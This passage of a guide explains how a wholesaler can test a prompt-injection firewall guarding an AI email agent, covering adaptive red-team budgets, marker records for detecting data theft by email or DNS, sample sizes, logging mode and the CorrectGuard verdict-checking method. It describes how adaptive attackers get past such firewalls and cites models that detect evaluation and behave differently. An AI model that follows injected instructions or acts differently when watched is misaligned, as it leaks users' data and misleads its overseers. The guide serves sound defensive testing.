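Even the difference of six attacks may be due to chance. Because each arm faces the same attacks, the wholesaler can compare the results attack by attack, as Miller recommends. Suppose nine attacks succeeded only without the firewall and three succeeded only with it, which is possible because a model's replies vary. The firewall's benefit is then 1 percentage point with a margin of error of 1.1 points, so the true benefit could be zero. Comparing only the totals would give a margin of 2.3 points. Clustering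 would probably widen both margins.

"No defence" here means the same model without the optional safeguards that its provider runs around it. Nobody can remove the resistance that the model learned in training. Some providers don't let customers turn the safeguards off, which would leave the wholesaler with only the second and fourth arms, but these matter most for its decision.

Before each run, the testers should restore the same copy of the inbox and database. Otherwise, an email sent during one attack could affect the next run. They should also measure task completion directly instead of inferring it from false positives. Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted no false positives for their Sanitizer, which rewrites tool outputs, yet the agent's task completion rate without an attack was nine percentage points lower with the Sanitizer than without it.

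The undefended arm also shows whether the attacks work without the firewall. If almost none succeed there, the test can't show that the firewall prevents anything. This is quite likely with the most resistant current models, so a wholesaler using one would have to rely mainly on attacks tailored to its system.

### Commission an adaptive test with limits

Skilled attackers with enough time will probably get past any current system. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack worked against every model, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. The wholesaler should therefore set a fixed budget for the test and measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

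Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested defences in three stages, each applied only to the cases where earlier attacks had failed. The first stage used an existing attack, the second used seven deceptive templates, and the third used a language model that had information about the defence and refined its attacks over ten rounds. After the first stage, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, had let through 8% of attacks and the Sanitizer 0%, so both would have looked strong if the test had stopped there. The totals rose to 72% for PromptArmor and 12.5% for the Sanitizer after the second stage, and to 75.5% and 30% after the third.

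The wholesaler and the testers could agree on these rules:

- Three testers work for ten days and make at most 2,000 attempts, with an AI attacker to help them.
- They know which firewall the company uses and have its public documentation. In half of the attempts, they also see the firewall's verdicts, as an attacker with a copy of the product would.
- They develop attacks on one set of tasks, and the wholesaler scores them on another. NIST used this method in its hijacking test, and the attacks also worked in three simulated settings for which the testers had not designed them.
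- They use test accounts and invented records. The firewall vendor and the model provider give written permission, and the testers leave other customers' systems alone.
- They continue after the first success until the budget runs out, so that the wholesaler can see whether they found one weakness or many.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply even if all 2,000 attempts fail, because the attempts build on one another and aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try. The wholesaler could conclude only that this team failed with this budget.

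### Check whether marker data left

A firewall's log lists only what the firewall flagged, so it omits any theft the firewall missed. The testers should plant marker records in the test database and aim the attacks at them. They should also run the mail server, website and DNS server that the attacks try to send the data to. An attack counts as a theft if a marker reaches any of them, whether or not the firewall raised an alarm.

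An agent might encode or reword the data, so the testers should examine every message and request that reaches their servers, not just search for the exact marker. They should record any without a recognisable marker separately as possible leaks, since these show at least that the agent contacted the attacker.

A count of zero thefts is meaningful only if the testers would have noticed one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue in medicine, where "no serious adverse effects" may only mean that nobody looked carefully. Before the test, the wholesaler should turn off the firewall and send a marker out by each route, such as email, an image address, a web request and a DNS lookup. If any marker doesn't appear in the records, the testers need to fix their monitoring before they start.

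### The size of the test

| Part of the test | Size | Reason for the size |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs for setting the threshold | 5,000 | The vendor can aim for no more than one alarm |
| Harmless outputs for measuring false alarms | 10,000 | Up to four alarms still show a rate below 0.1% |
| Harmless tasks in each arm | 300 | If the firewall blocks none, the true share is below about 1% |
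| Theft attacks | 60 families of 10 | If it misses none, the bound is 5% of families |
| False-summary attacks | 30 families of 10 | If it misses none, the bound is about 10% of families |
| Adaptive test | 2,000 attempts in ten days | A budget, not a statistical sample |

Running each of the 900 fixed attacks ten times in each arm would show how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. Together with the harmless tasks, that makes about 37,000 runs. If each run takes a minute, 40 copies of the agent working in parallel would need about 16 hours.

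Repeating each attack doesn't replace testing new attack families. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but even unlimited repeats would cut the original variance by no more than two thirds. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which in this test means the choice of attacks.

### What to report

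The testers should publish at least the following results, with the product's version and settings, so that another company can judge whether the results apply to its own agent.

| Result | What to give |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | The rate at the threshold fixed in advance, the false-positive rate at that threshold, the number of families and the clustered margin of error |
| Attack goals and languages | Separate counts for theft and false summaries, and for each language |
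| Harmless work | The share of tasks that the firewall blocked and the share that the agent completed in each arm |
| Attack success | The rate after one and ten attempts in each arm, and the number of adaptive attempts before the first theft |
| Delay | The typical and slowest 1% of checks, and the time added to a whole task |
| Load and failure | What the agent did when the firewall was overloaded, slow or unreachable |

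Separate detection rates for each language matter because an attacker can choose the language with the lowest rate. A firewall that catches 98% of attacks in four languages and 50% in the fifth averages 88%, but an attacker who writes in the fifth would get half of the attacks past it. Each theft family appears in all five languages, so the comparison doesn't depend on one language having easier attacks.

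The wholesaler can test the firewall under load by sending traffic at its normal peak and then at twice that rate, with known attacks mixed in, because a firewall that detects attacks well in a quiet test may skip checks when it is busy. The testers should also disconnect the firewall, delay its responses beyond the time limit and send it a very long document. In each case, they should record whether the agent stopped or continued without a check, and whether anyone received an alert.

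### Start in logging mode

Even a careful test can differ from live use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and 87 papers, points out that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that can't reproduce real conditions. It also cites cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. According to the report, validated methods for monitoring systems after release are still at an early stage.

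The wholesaler could first run the firewall for four weeks with blocking turned off, so that it only records its verdicts and raises alerts. Staff would read every alert and work out how many tasks blocking would have stopped. If the false-positive rate is much higher than in the test, the test traffic probably wasn't representative, and the company should adjust the settings and measure again before it turns on blocking. Because the firewall won't stop attacks during these weeks, the agent should need a clerk's approval to email a new address.

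### Look for misses in the traffic the firewall allowed

Alarms reveal false positives but not missed attacks, which are in the traffic the firewall allowed. Reading a random sample of that traffic is a poor way to find them. If the agent reads a million outputs a year and the firewall misses two attacks, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.6% chance of containing either. Finding no attacks in the sample would show only that they make up less than about 0.1% of the allowed traffic.

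Staff should therefore concentrate on the items most likely to be misses, such as texts that scored just below the threshold, emails from new senders and anything the agent read shortly before an unusual action. If they read a tenth of the texts in one of these groups, each miss they find represents about ten in that group. They should still read some items at random, because a new kind of attack may fall outside these groups.

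The wholesaler can also send a few of its reserved attacks, aimed at marker records, to a test mailbox each month. This directly measures detection in the live system. It would also reveal if an administrator had accidentally switched off a check, which might otherwise go unnoticed for months.

### CorrectGuard, for traffic that nobody may read

Privacy rules or contracts may forbid staff to read the traffic at all. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose using a second model to estimate which of a closed guardrail's verdicts are wrong. The three researchers work for Microsoft. Their method has three steps:

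1. Run the guardrail on public texts with known labels, and record whether each verdict was right.
2. Use these records to teach a second model to predict whether a verdict is right, given only the text and the verdict.
3. Apply that model to the private traffic, so that software reads the texts but no person does.

The researchers used 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, and always tested the second model on a dataset it had not learned from. They used three open-weight guardrails in place of closed commercial ones. The guardrails' verdicts were right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, so assuming that every verdict was right would have been equally accurate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the second model and ten labelled examples in its prompt, the best versions correctly judged 84%, 79% and 83% of the verdicts.

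These gains are useful, but they don't give the wholesaler a detection rate. Most versions that used other models produced a probability that each verdict was right, and even the best versions' probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using them to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. The two most successful versions improved the weakest guardrail's results on 11 of the 13 datasets, but not on a collection of data-extraction attacks, which are close to the wholesaler's main concern.

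The scores are better at ranking verdicts. A company that wanted no more than 10% of its accepted verdicts to be wrong could accept the highest-scoring 24 to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guardrail, and send the rest to a stronger automated check. These shares would be different in an office, where almost all the text is harmless, so the wholesaler would have to choose its own cut-off using labelled data.

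A stricter version works when even software may not read the text. It replaces each text with a 3,072-bit fingerprint, with random noise added to protect privacy. At the same 10% error limit, the company could accept 14% of one guardrail's verdicts and less than 2% of the verdicts from the other two. For now, a company with such strict rules would learn more from sending its own test attacks through the system.

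### Retest after every update

A detection rate applies to one version of the firewall with one version of the model. The wholesaler's contract should require notice of updates and, if possible, let the wholesaler keep the old version for a few weeks. The wholesaler can then run both versions on the same harmless outputs and reserved attacks and compare the results item by item, which reveals smaller changes than two separate tests would.

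After a minor firewall update, retesting with 3,000 harmless outputs and some reserved families may be enough. A new model requires rerunning all four arms, even if the firewall is unchanged. If the new model resists most of the attacks that the firewall used to stop, the firewall may prevent far fewer thefts while blocking just as many legitimate tasks.
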